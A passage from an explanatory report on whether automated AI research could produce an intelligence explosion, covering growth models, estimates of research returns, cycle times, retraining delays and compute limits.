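- λ, which is at most 1, captures duplicated effort. If λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as fast, because they get in each other's way and sometimes do the same work.
- β, which is greater than 0, captures ideas getting harder to find. Each time A doubles, the same research effort produces a percentage growth rate that is lower by a factor of 2^β.

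With a fixed number of human researchers, percentage growth must slow, because new ideas get harder to find and nothing compensates for it. Jones attributed steady growth to a continuing increase in the number of researchers.

AI changes the equation because A now helps to determine L. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour is the computing power C multiplied by the efficiency with which they use it, so L = C·A. Substituting this into the equation gives

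dA/dt = δ (C·A)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

In a software-only loop, the stock of chips stays the same, so C is constant. Everything in front of A is then constant too, and A grows at a rate proportional to A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β.

The exponent p determines the kind of growth. If p = 1, growth is exponential. If p < 1, the percentage growth rate declines. If p > 1, this rate rises, and in the model A passes every finite level before a fixed date. This is called "singular growth". The exponent exceeds 1 exactly when λ − β is positive. Because β is positive, this is equivalent to r > 1, where r = λ/β.

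The ratio r = λ/β is the returns parameter. If research labour and efficiency both grow at constant percentage rates over a long period, the equation holds only if λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. Efficiency therefore grows r times as fast as labour, so it doubles r times each time cumulative research input doubles.

There is also a more intuitive way to get the threshold. After one doubling of A, the next doubling takes 2^β times as much research, because ideas are harder to find. But the same chips can now run twice as many AI researchers, who together do research 2^λ times as fast. If 2^λ is greater than 2^β, the next doubling takes less time than the last one.

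*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which this report calls p. This report's r and p both have a threshold of 1, so either can be used to tell whether growth accelerates, but their values generally differ away from that threshold. With λ = 0.6, for example, this report's r = 2 corresponds to p = 1.3.

### Three worked cases

Suppose that λ = 0.6 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes four months. Only β differs between the cases:

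| β | r | p | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 1.68 times | 1.11 times | 67 months | none |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.41 times | 0.93 times | 30 months | about 60 months |
| 0.3 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.23 times | 0.81 times | 19 months | about 21 months |

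In the first case, each doubling takes about 11 per cent longer than the one before, so progress slows throughout, even though AI systems do all the research and become a thousand times more efficient. In the second case, each doubling is about 7 per cent shorter, so the doublings take 4, 3.7, 3.5, 3.2 months and so on. This infinite series adds up to 4/(1 − 0.933), or about 60 months. In the third case, the series adds up to about 21 months, and all the doublings after the first thousandfold gain take less than three months in total.

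The infinite result need not be taken literally, because it arises from an equation that treats improvement as continuous instead of as a series of rounds that each take time, and that sets no upper limit on efficiency. The first three doublings take 13 months when r = 0.8 and 11 months when r = 1.2, so an observer might find it very hard to tell early on whether the process was above or below the threshold.

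The first thousandfold gain looks much the same just above the threshold as just below it. It takes about 35 months with r = 1.07 and about 44 months with r = 0.95, although the first process is in principle heading for infinity and the second is slowing down.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how strongly. If both were half as large as in the second case (λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25), r would still be 1.2, but the doublings would converge after about 117 months instead of 60. The total time also scales in proportion to the length of the first doubling. If the first doubling took nine months, the second case would need about 134 months.

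### Estimating r from past research

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the research input behind it. The reasoning, as described by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, is that if algorithms improved faster than research inputs grew, the returns appear strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of innovation.

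There is little doubt that ideas get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. An eighteenfold increase is a little over four doublings of research input, while chip density doubled about twenty times in the same four decades or so. Each doubling of input thus yielded nearly five doublings of output, so r was still well above 1.

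Chips are not software, however, and a software-only loop needs its own estimates. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) obtained one from computer chess, and Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) from computer vision. Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) estimated r for both vision and language models. Daniel Eth and Davidson (2025) compared how fast efficiency had doubled in several areas with how fast the inputs had grown. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collected these figures and added a new one:

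| Source | Area | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | several areas | none | 1–4 |

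Most of the central estimates are above 1, but four of the six ranges span 1. The only central estimate below 1 is for chess, which gives some support to Felten's choice of example. But his logarithmic law would require much lower returns, because near-linear growth corresponds to a p of about 0 and therefore an r of at most 0.5. All the central estimates are higher than that, so the evidence against near-linear growth is clearer than the evidence for an explosion.

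The estimates are also less precise than they look, because they depend heavily on what counts as research input. Tadepalli gets 1.07 by dividing the logarithm of annual efficiency growth (about 2.5 times) by the logarithm of annual staff growth at the leading AI companies (about 2.4 times). If the computing power used for experiments also counts as an input, the input has grown faster and r drops to 0.8. Tadepalli also mentions that research and engineering staff across the sector have grown by only about 23 per cent a year. Using that rate instead would give an r of more than 4.

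The growth of efficiency is just as uncertain. One of Tadepalli's sources is the falling price of running publicly available models at a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions. After subtracting the effect of better hardware, this implies that efficiency improves by a factor of 3.2 per year. For another source, Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained old network designs with and without particular innovations. They found that nearly all of the progress between 2012 and 2023 came from changes whose benefits depend on the scale of the training run. The remaining changes improved efficiency by a factor of 2.6 over those eleven years. With Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, the first source alone would give an r of about 1.4 and the second about 0.1. The low figure matters for a software-only loop because training runs may not keep growing.

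Tadepalli gives the price data half the weight and divides the other half among three estimates from training. These sources cover different years. The staff growth figures mostly cover the period since late 2022, the price data run from April 2024 to November 2025, and the training estimates begin in 2012.

This mismatch adds to a theoretical problem, which is that the ratio of the two growth rates equals λ/β only if both have been steady for a long time. When a hiring boom begins, efficiency takes a while to respond, so the ratio is temporarily lower than the true r. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists measuring the return to research when these growth rates are not steady as future work.

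Estimates from past research may also not apply to AI research, however much data they use. Yudkowsky suspected that scientific progress disappoints partly for social reasons, with each new researcher diluting the average contribution. If so, ideas have not become as hard to find as the estimates imply, and AI systems that avoid the social problems might get higher returns. But thousands of copies of one model might duplicate each other's work more than people do, which would lower λ.

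### Gains that spread or get lost

All these estimates assume that a more efficient AI system contributes fully to the next round. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* drops this assumption. Its reproduction number is R = χa/σ, where a is how much a gain in capability could raise later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives the development process, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If capability is the logarithm of efficiency and none of the benefit is lost (χ = 1), then a is λ, σ is β, and R equals r.

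The factor χ can make a large difference when r is close to 1. Good ideas may fail evaluation, wait for human review or never get into the next model. If r is 1.2 but a fifth of the benefit is lost this way, the effective value is 0.96 and the loop is below the threshold. More money or staff would speed up such a loop without lifting it above the threshold, because in the paper's basic model they affect the pace of research but not R.

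Gains at one AI company can also spread to others, because companies hire each other's researchers, read each other's papers and use the same tools. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7, so neither could sustain a loop alone, but each also gains 0.4 from progress at the other. If both improve together, the combined number is 1.1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* proves the general version of this result for any number of companies. An estimate for a single company may therefore miss a loop that runs through the whole industry.

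Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the idea to the economy. They model a network of research sectors in which progress or automation in one makes research in the others more productive. The model has a technological feedback loop, in which better software might, for example, help design better chips, which then help produce better software. It also has an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

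Suppose the standard model is changed so that each doubling of software efficiency also leads, through better chips or higher revenue, to a quarter of a doubling of computing power, an increase of about 19 per cent. AI labour then grows 1.25 times as fast as efficiency in percentage terms, so an r of 0.8 is enough to reach the threshold. The software-only condition is therefore stricter than necessary if software gains also lead to more computing power.

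In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The simulation starts with software research already fully automated, and it is calibrated to trends in AI progress, so uncertainty about those trends also applies to the result. They also find that bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion if automation advances quickly enough. Tadepalli examines how quickly it has to advance.

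The value of r may also change. In the standard model, ideas get harder to find at the same rate forever, so A never reaches a limit. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* considers a research approach that can yield only a limited amount of further progress. As capability nears the limit, σ rises without bound and the reproduction number falls towards zero. A loop may therefore start above the threshold, accelerate for a while and then drop below it, unless somebody discovers a new approach. Past data cannot show how much progress remains, so even a precise estimate of r would apply only to the near future.

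### Cheaper AI labour and smarter AI

In the standard model, A measures efficiency, so the explosion is in the amount of AI labour. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also do research on making themselves more intelligent. But the model also makes the optimistic assumption that AI systems can already do all of the research and only need to become more numerous.

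Tadepalli objects to treating a larger number of researchers as a substitute for ability. The standard model implies that some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. That is hard to believe, and it is equally hard to believe that enough copies of a mediocre AI system would outperform him.

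Tadepalli therefore divides AI research into many tasks and distinguishes two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI systems can do. Efficiency is how much work they do on those tasks per unit of computing power. The tasks complement each other, so extra work on one only partly makes up for a shortage on another.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit research output. Let α be the share of tasks that AI can do, and let s be the elasticity of substitution, or how easily work on one task replaces work on another. Even unlimited AI labour cannot raise output above 1/(1−α)^(1/(1−s)) times what the human researchers could produce alone. With Tadepalli's value of s = 0.61, automating half the tasks allows at most a sixfold increase, and automating 90 per cent allows at most about a 370-fold increase. If tasks could not replace each other at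 all (s = 0), the limits would be twofold and tenfold.

If only capability improves, AI systems take over more and more tasks, but the same chips have to do them all, so their labour is spread more thinly. Total labour can never exceed what the humans and the existing AI systems supply together. In effect, the number of AI researchers stops growing while new ideas keep getting harder to find.

There are two returns parameters, one for efficiency and one for capability, and an explosion requires both to exceed 1. In the long run, the smaller one determines how fast progress accelerates or slows down.

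The efficiency figure is the 1.07 in the table above. Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks and of who can do them. Tadepalli therefore estimates it from data collected by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of the growth to software and the rest to computing power. He calculates from the distribution of task lengths that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. The resulting returns parameter for capability is 3.45.

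The evidence for this number is thin. The distribution of long tasks comes from only 15 tasks of more than four hours, none longer than 18.5 hours, in a set that METR designed to test AI systems. Research projects that take months are far outside that range. No one has directly estimated how well AI labour can substitute for human researchers across tasks. Using Tadepalli's most pessimistic value for either the task distribution or the elasticity alone still gives about 1.4, but using both gives 0.54. His conclusion that capability is probably improving fast enough is therefore plausible but could easily be wrong.

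Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing the inputs at random from the ranges in the published evidence. The efficiency parameter exceeded 1 in 56 per cent of them, the capability parameter in 85 per cent, and both in 49 per cent. He stresses that the last figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. A more informative result is that efficiency was the lower of the two parameters in 80 per cent of the simulations. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs combined. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, and in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

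These results come from Tadepalli's model, in which people always do some of the tasks, and experiments use no computing power. The model counts an AI system as more efficient if it does a task better than before, even at the same cost, and it defines capability only over tasks that humans can already do. If an AI system became better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would treat this as more labour on a task that AI could already perform. It therefore excludes an explosion that comes from superhuman research judgement, and so leaves out much of what Good meant by designing better machines.

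## How long each round of improvement takes

AI systems improve in rounds, and each system must exist before it can start work on its successor, whereas the standard growth model treats improvement as continuous. The speed of the loop therefore depends on how long each round takes (the cycle time) as well as on the yield. The most dramatic forecasts assume that the cycle time keeps shrinking because the AI systems doing the research run on the chips they improve.

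### Solomonoff's argument

Suppose engineers need two years to double computers' speed, and AI systems that are just as good at the job take over. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to 4, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers quotes a 1996 version by Yudkowsky, in which speed doubles every two "subjective" years, meaning years as the AI systems experience them. Chalmers adds that if each machine were also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within the same four years.

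Later authors trace this series to Ray Solomonoff, but his own model was different. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, counted researchers and did not consider how fast each one thinks. He used two equations:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = k·c

In Solomonoff's model, c is the size of the computer-science community, human and artificial, and x is the amount of computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on AI researchers. Solomonoff chose the constant k so that the original human community would double x every four years. Once there are as many artificial researchers as human ones, the doubling takes two years. More researchers make computers cheaper, and cheaper computers pay for more researchers, so c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive R.

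The date of the limit depends surprisingly little on how much is spent. If R = 1, each year's spending would buy a second community at the initial prices, and Solomonoff calculated that the limit would come after 4.62 years. It would come after 11.11 years with a tenth of that spending, and after 21.51 years with a hundredth. He thought a tenth was realistic. He estimated that by about 2025 ten thousand machines with the power of a human brain would cost 100 million dollars, and that someone might spend 10 million a year on them.

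He did not take the infinity literally, and predicted growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. His equations assume that computing costs keep falling exponentially. Past declines had required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he admitted to having only "a faith based on performance of the past" that more would be discovered.

### Moravec's refinement

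In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec tested how much of this optimism the argument needs. He assumed that every new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers by the same factor. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce the knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, then speed doubles every time the time left before the singularity halves. He noted that an observer might mistake part of this curve for an ordinary exponential.

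Moravec thought the assumption too generous, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. He found that the singularity occurs even if computing power grows only as the square of knowledge. If computing power is directly proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential and there is no singularity.

The same contrast appears if we count generations of machines. Suppose the first generation takes two years to design its successor. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the rounds take 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, which adds up to about 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, they take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on, and the total grows without limit. The loop would complete its thousandth round after about 15 years and its millionth after about 29, so progress would be very fast but would never become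 infinite.

In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) examined the boundary between growth with and without a singularity. If x grows at a rate of x^p, as in the standard model, the singularity comes later as p falls towards 1. It comes at time 1 if p = 2, at time 10 if p = 1.1 and at time 100 if p = 1.01. A growth rate of x(1 + log x) gives a double exponential without a singularity, but x(1 + log x)^2 gives a singularity. Nobody could use data on real AI research to tell these formulas apart.

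In a 1999 mailing-list exchange, *Re: Hans Moravec*, the programmer Hal Finney objected that knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to computing power, because returns would diminish and there would be "friction" in coordinating more and more computers and people. A harsher reply complained that such exercises try to reinvent fifty years of research on economic growth. The standard growth model addresses much of this criticism because it includes both duplicated effort and ideas that get harder to find, but it has no term for time spent waiting.

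### Faster thinking and more copies

A company with better chips or more efficient AI systems can run the same AI researchers faster, as in the series that ends after four years, or run more of them, as in Solomonoff's equations. Chalmers calls the growth in numbers a "population explosion".

Adding people is a poor substitute for thinking faster when each step depends on the one before. If a project has twelve steps that each need a month of thought, a team that thinks ten times as fast finishes in about five weeks. A team with ten times as many members can divide up the work within a step, but it can't begin the next step until it has the result. In the standard model with λ = 0.6, ten times as many researchers make progress only about four times as fast.

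Running more copies of an AI system does not make any one chain of reasoning finish sooner, because a language model writes its text one piece at a time and each piece depends on the earlier ones. A thousand copies can, however, try a thousand approaches to a problem, which is very useful when nobody knows which approach will work.

In an afterthought to his paper, Solomonoff suggested building one larger mind as a third use for extra computing power. He argued that two scientists working more or less independently get about twice as much done as one, whereas a single machine with twice the capacity gets much more than twice as much done. Scientists can share only what they can put into words, but all parts of a machine could quickly access one another in full detail. If he was right, the standard model's assumption that λ is at most 1 is too pessimistic. However, copies of a language model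 that send each other written messages are more like his scientists than his machine.

### Waiting

However fast the researchers think, a round also includes time in which they wait for something else, such as a training run or a delivery of chips. The computer designer Gene Amdahl described the general problem in 1967, when he argued that the parts of a computation that cannot run in parallel limit the benefit of adding processors. The result, now known as Amdahl's law, applies to any process that someone can only partly accelerate. If a share p of the original time becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes

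1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast.

Suppose a round takes ten months, with nine spent thinking and one spent waiting. If AI systems think 100 times as fast as the people they replace, the nine months shrink to less than three days, but the round still takes about 33 days. With p = 0.9 and s = 100, the formula gives a speed-up of 9.2. Making the AI systems ten times faster raises this only to 9.9, and infinitely fast thinking would give 10. Halving the waiting time while keeping s = 100 would raise the speed-up to about 17.

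So the value of faster thinking depends on how long the waiting is, which varies enormously. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), Toby Ord of Oxford University estimates that redesigning a scaffold takes seconds, improving the training method of a large model takes months, and designing a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography (the method that prints the finest patterns on today's chips) takes decades. Karpathy's agent averaged one experiment every four minutes, but only because its language model was tiny. Training a leading model took about three months in early 2025, and one to two years passed between releases, according to *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

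AI companies do not have to publish such figures. Ord suggests that governments could require them to report their current cycle times, especially for pretraining (the main training run) and for the later training in which a model practises tasks with checkable answers.

An AI system can avoid some waiting when its results come from a program. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that an AI system can quickly make potentially billions of attempts at a simulated task, citing AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, which mastered chess in four hours of training. Chess has exact rules that a computer can run quickly, but finding out whether a drug works or whether a company's customers like a product requires waiting for results from the real world.

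A shortage of training data could also cause delays. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, Forethought argues that once AI systems surpass people, they can no longer learn from human experts and will have to create better data than any that exists. It expects this to slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it, because training by trial and error can already produce better-than-human data.

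### Why rounds of fixed length never reach infinity

Ord observes that all feedback loops of this kind advance in steps. His example is a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second for each trip, so the volume rises in steps. A smooth curve describes this well enough because the steps are so short. In AI research a step might take months or years, and then a smooth curve can be badly wrong.

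Suppose capability A starts at 1 and increases by A² in each round. The continuous version of this rule, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one unit of time, here the length of one round. In rounds, A goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. It grows very quickly but never becomes infinite, because only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same argument applies to any rule that adds a finite amount per round. Ord points out that there would be no singularity even if each round added e^A, which makes capability grow like an ever taller tower of exponentials. There would also be no singularity if the rounds got shorter, as long as they never fell below some minimum length.

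Singular growth therefore requires the cycle time to approach zero, and to do so quickly enough. Ord proves a theorem that gives the exact conditions. Let T_n be the length of the nth round and ΔA_n the amount of capability it adds. Capability passes every finite level before a fixed date if and only if

- the lengths T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … add up to a finite total, and
- the gains ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + … add up to infinity.

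Ord calls the requirement that the lengths of the rounds have a finite total the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. He calls the requirement that the gains have no finite total the boundlessness condition. If the Zeno condition fails, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date. If the boundlessness condition fails, capability stays below some ceiling. If both conditions hold, all the rounds finish by a fixed date, and capability has passed every level by then.

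Larger gains cannot make up for rounds that shrink too slowly. Imagine two loops that start at a capability of 1 and have a first round of one month:

| | Length of round n | Effect of round n | Capability after four rounds (about two months) | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop X | 1/n months | multiplies A by 2^A | a number with 620 digits | never |
| Loop Y | 1/n^1.01 months | adds 1/n | about 3 | after about 101 months |

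Ord uses these two rules to show how sharp the theorem is, but their numbers also show that it is a poor guide to speed. Loop X has no singularity because its rounds, though they get shorter, add up to an infinite time. Loop Y has one, yet anyone living through the first two months would find X much more alarming. The theorem classifies loops by their behavior in the infinite limit, which no real process reaches.

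Accounting for how long each round takes usefully corrects the standard model. In the worked case with r = 2, the model's equation fits infinitely many doublings into a final stretch of less than three months. A single training run took about that long in 2025, so the equation must stop being accurate well before the end.

### Super-exponential growth without a singularity

In the standard model, growth that is faster than exponential always leads to a singularity. Other continuous models allow exceptions, such as Moravec's double exponential, but only for a very narrow range of equations. Ord shows that if each round of improvement has a minimum length, super-exponential growth without a singularity becomes the normal case. He gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If this pattern continued, the measure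 would rise about 310-fold in a year but would never reach infinity.

A doubling time combines the length of a round with its yield, so doubling times alone don't show whether rounds are getting shorter. In the A² example, capability doubles more than five times in the round that takes it from 42 to 1,806. If every round lasts three months, that is one doubling about every 17 days, and in the next round capability doubles about every 8 days. The doubling time keeps falling towards zero even though the rounds never get shorter.

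Ord considers it very unlikely that developers can make the cycle time arbitrarily small. A minimum cycle time would remove the singularity from Solomonoff's series, but the remaining growth would still overwhelm any institution that plans in years. If no round can take less than three months, the first four doublings still take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and are complete after 3.75 years. Speed then doubles every three months, which is a 16-fold annual increase. Without the minimum, speed would become infinite at the end of the fourth year. With it, speed has risen 32-fold by then and about 540-million-fold after ten years. At the original pace of one doubling every two years, the ten-year increase would be 32-fold.

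The example assumes that each round doubles speed. If each round added only a fixed amount, growth at the floor would be linear. If each round multiplied capability by more than the last, growth would remain super-exponential. Ord finds a constant proportional gain quite plausible, and this leads him to divide an intelligence explosion into phases:

0. People do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
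1. AI systems take over more of the work and the cycle time falls, so the growth rate rises. This is the super-exponential phase.
2. The cycle time reaches its floor. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
3. Capability approaches a ceiling, and growth slows to a stop.

A self-improvement loop might level off before it reaches the greatest intelligence that is physically possible. Ord lists several limits it might reach first, such as the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, or a lack of training data on subjects that people have never written about. The loop might also stall early because of some weakness in the AI system that started it, so two intelligence explosions could end at very different levels.

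Ord's phases depend on an untested guess that the short loops run out of improvements unless the long ones advance too. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold many times during one training run, so if scaffolds could improve indefinitely, the length of a training run would not set a minimum time for each round of improvement. Ord thinks an agent that keeps redesigning its scaffold around an unchanged model would soon stop making progress. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results fit this view, though its run was short.

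Ord's results also limit what anyone can infer from measurements, because the conditions for a singularity concern the whole future course of the loop, and slow growth can be followed by faster growth. An estimate of r above 1 is therefore some evidence for explosive growth over the measured range, but it can't confirm a singularity, and an estimate below 1 can't rule one out. Ord recommends also tracking how quickly the cycle time is falling and how much further it could fall.

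The danger does not depend on research continuing to accelerate. If AI systems made research ten times as fast and it then stayed at that speed, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate.

### Retraining from scratch

The most obvious candidate for a minimum time per round is the full training run that each newly trained successor needs. Forethought examined this in what it calls a rough research note and found that retraining slows the acceleration of software progress but does not prevent it.

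The reasoning starts from the number of times software efficiency must double before the pace of progress doubles, a quantity closely related to r. Forethought's central estimate is five, though it could be as low as two or higher than ten. In the worked cases of the standard model, it is ten for r = 1.2 and a little over three for r = 2. For the whole loop to run twice as fast, training runs must also take half as long. Developers can achieve this by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computation, instead of the more capable model they would normally train. The pace of progress then doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer.

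Retraining matters much more when progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If one doubling of efficiency were enough to double the pace of progress without retraining, two doublings would be needed with it.

Forethought also simulated the process, beginning just after a company has trained an AI system that can do all of its AI research. In the version without retraining, all the computing power goes into finding better algorithms, which take effect immediately. With retraining, half goes into research and half into further training. The simulations gave these times until capability becomes infinite in the model:

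| Efficiency doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, after a 100-day initial run | Retraining, after a 30-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | none given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

In the simulation, retraining makes the process two to three and a half times as long, compared with 20 per cent longer in the simple argument. Forethought attributes the difference to when training runs become shorter. The simple argument assumes that companies shorten them gradually as progress speeds up. The simulation assumes that full automation arrives while training still takes 100 days and software already improves about ten times as fast as in 2025. Retraining therefore delays progress more if AI takes over research suddenly than if it does so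 gradually. Forethought concludes that the explosion is unlikely to finish in less than ten months unless training runs are already much shorter when it begins, or AI systems gain a lot from improvements that need no retraining.

In the simulation, new training adds to the training the model already has, so it doesn't quite test starting from scratch. Forethought mentions that Ege Erdil built a version in which every model starts from scratch, but gives no results from it. Part of the delay also comes from splitting the chips between research and training, not from waiting.

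A more important assumption is that every doubling of efficiency can halve the training time. After ten halvings, a three-month run would take about two hours. Forethought says that this requires companies to spread the training over enough chips at once, and that retraining could otherwise slow the explosion much more. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum that further improvements can't reduce. The two analyses are compatible because Forethought's argument applies while training runs can still get shorter, and Ord's describes what happens afterwards. Together they imply that progress could accelerate despite retraining, but that the need to retrain would probably end the acceleration eventually.

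### How the measure changes the result

Capability can appear to grow in different ways on different scales, as with the skill of the chess programs that Felten discussed. If capability A grows as e^(t²), its growth is super-exponential, but its logarithm grows only as t².

Ord shows that singular growth is less sensitive to the choice of measure. If a quantity passes every finite level by some date, its logarithm does so by the same date. So researchers who disagree about whether to use a scale or its logarithm must still agree on whether there is a singularity. The same holds for any two measures if neither can grow without bound unless the other does too.

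Some measures do not have this relationship. If an AI system makes one mistake in every 100 tasks, later one in every 1,000, and finally none, the average number of tasks between mistakes goes from 100 to 1,000 to infinity, while its success rate goes from 99 to 99.9 to 100 per cent. Ord compares this with the first mathematical description of a black hole, which had one singularity at the outer boundary and another at the centre. Physicists took decades to establish that only the outer one was an artefact of their coordinates.

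METR's time horizon is somewhat like the number of tasks between mistakes. A system with an infinite horizon could do tasks of the kind in METR's set with perfect reliability, however long they were. It could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power. A sharp rise in the horizon is therefore poor evidence of a similar rise in intelligence. The horizon also measures the length of task AI systems can manage rather than how quickly they complete a round of improvement, so it provides little evidence about whether the time per round is approaching zero.

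Even improvements in efficiency, the A in the standard model, may not improve general ability. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. On other problems, a system might stop improving no matter how much computing power it had.

### Acceleration from the inside

Speed is also hard to measure because it depends on the clock used. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter pointed out in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that if a whole society of minds ran on ever faster computers, its members would not notice any acceleration, because their thoughts and everything around them would speed up equally. In Solomonoff's series, every doubling takes two years by the clocks of the AIs doing the research. They would experience steady exponential progress forever, while people outside would see it all happen within four years.

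Hutter's observation helps separate speed from intelligence. If only speed increases, minds running on faster computers have the same thoughts in the same order as they would have had on slow ones. The explosion exists only relative to something that has not sped up. To an outsider who sets a deadline, though, a mind that does a year's work overnight will look far more capable than one that needs the whole year.

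If the AI researchers depended on the outside world, waiting for it would feel longer to them as they got faster. At 16 times human speed, a three-month wait for new chips would feel like four years. At a thousand times human speed, it would feel like 250 years.

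## Whether computing power and experiments limit the loop

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments run on chips. In a software-only loop, AI systems take over the research but the company still has the same chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands, so research labour could grow about a thousandfold with no more chips for experiments. The objection is that most of the extra researchers would be waiting for chips to run their experiments on.

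### Sandberg's list of limits

The futurist Anders Sandberg once asked an email discussion list what would most limit how fast intelligence can amplify itself. He suggested seven candidates: economic growth, investment, gathering empirical information, software complexity, hardware supply, bandwidth, and speed-of-light delays.

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) answered every item. They assumed that a human-level AI that understood its own design already existed, and asked only whether it could become a hundred or a thousand times as capable. They argued that governments and companies would invest heavily in any AI that worked, and that signals in the brain travel so slowly that a machine could think perhaps a thousand times as fast before bandwidth or the speed of light mattered. They added that an AI that could not untangle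 its own software could move to faster hardware instead. They conceded that the explosion would start slowly if the first such AI needed a supercomputer, because the world might then manage hundreds of copies within a couple of years, but not a million.

Loosemore and Goertzel took the limit from experiments more seriously. Some experiments may take a fixed time however many scientists work on them, though a clever scientist might find a quicker way to get the same information. They argued that laboratories are plainly short of good scientists, and that it would be a strange coincidence if they were also already running experiments as fast as possible. Companies complain that researchers are scarce and expensive, not that experiments take too long.

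The coincidence argument doesn't carry over to computing power. A company that buys both researchers and chips will spend on each until an extra dollar brings the same benefit from either, so we should expect it to be short of both at once. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that a leading AI company spends about two thirds of its research money on computing and a third on researchers. Clever scientists could still find quicker experiments, but how much that helps depends on how far cleverness can replace chips.

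### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, s. If researchers' wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, a company that minimises its costs will use s per cent more computing power per researcher. When s is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When s is below 1, they are complements. In the extreme case of s = 0, they are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are useless without right ones to match.

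The usual formula is the production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

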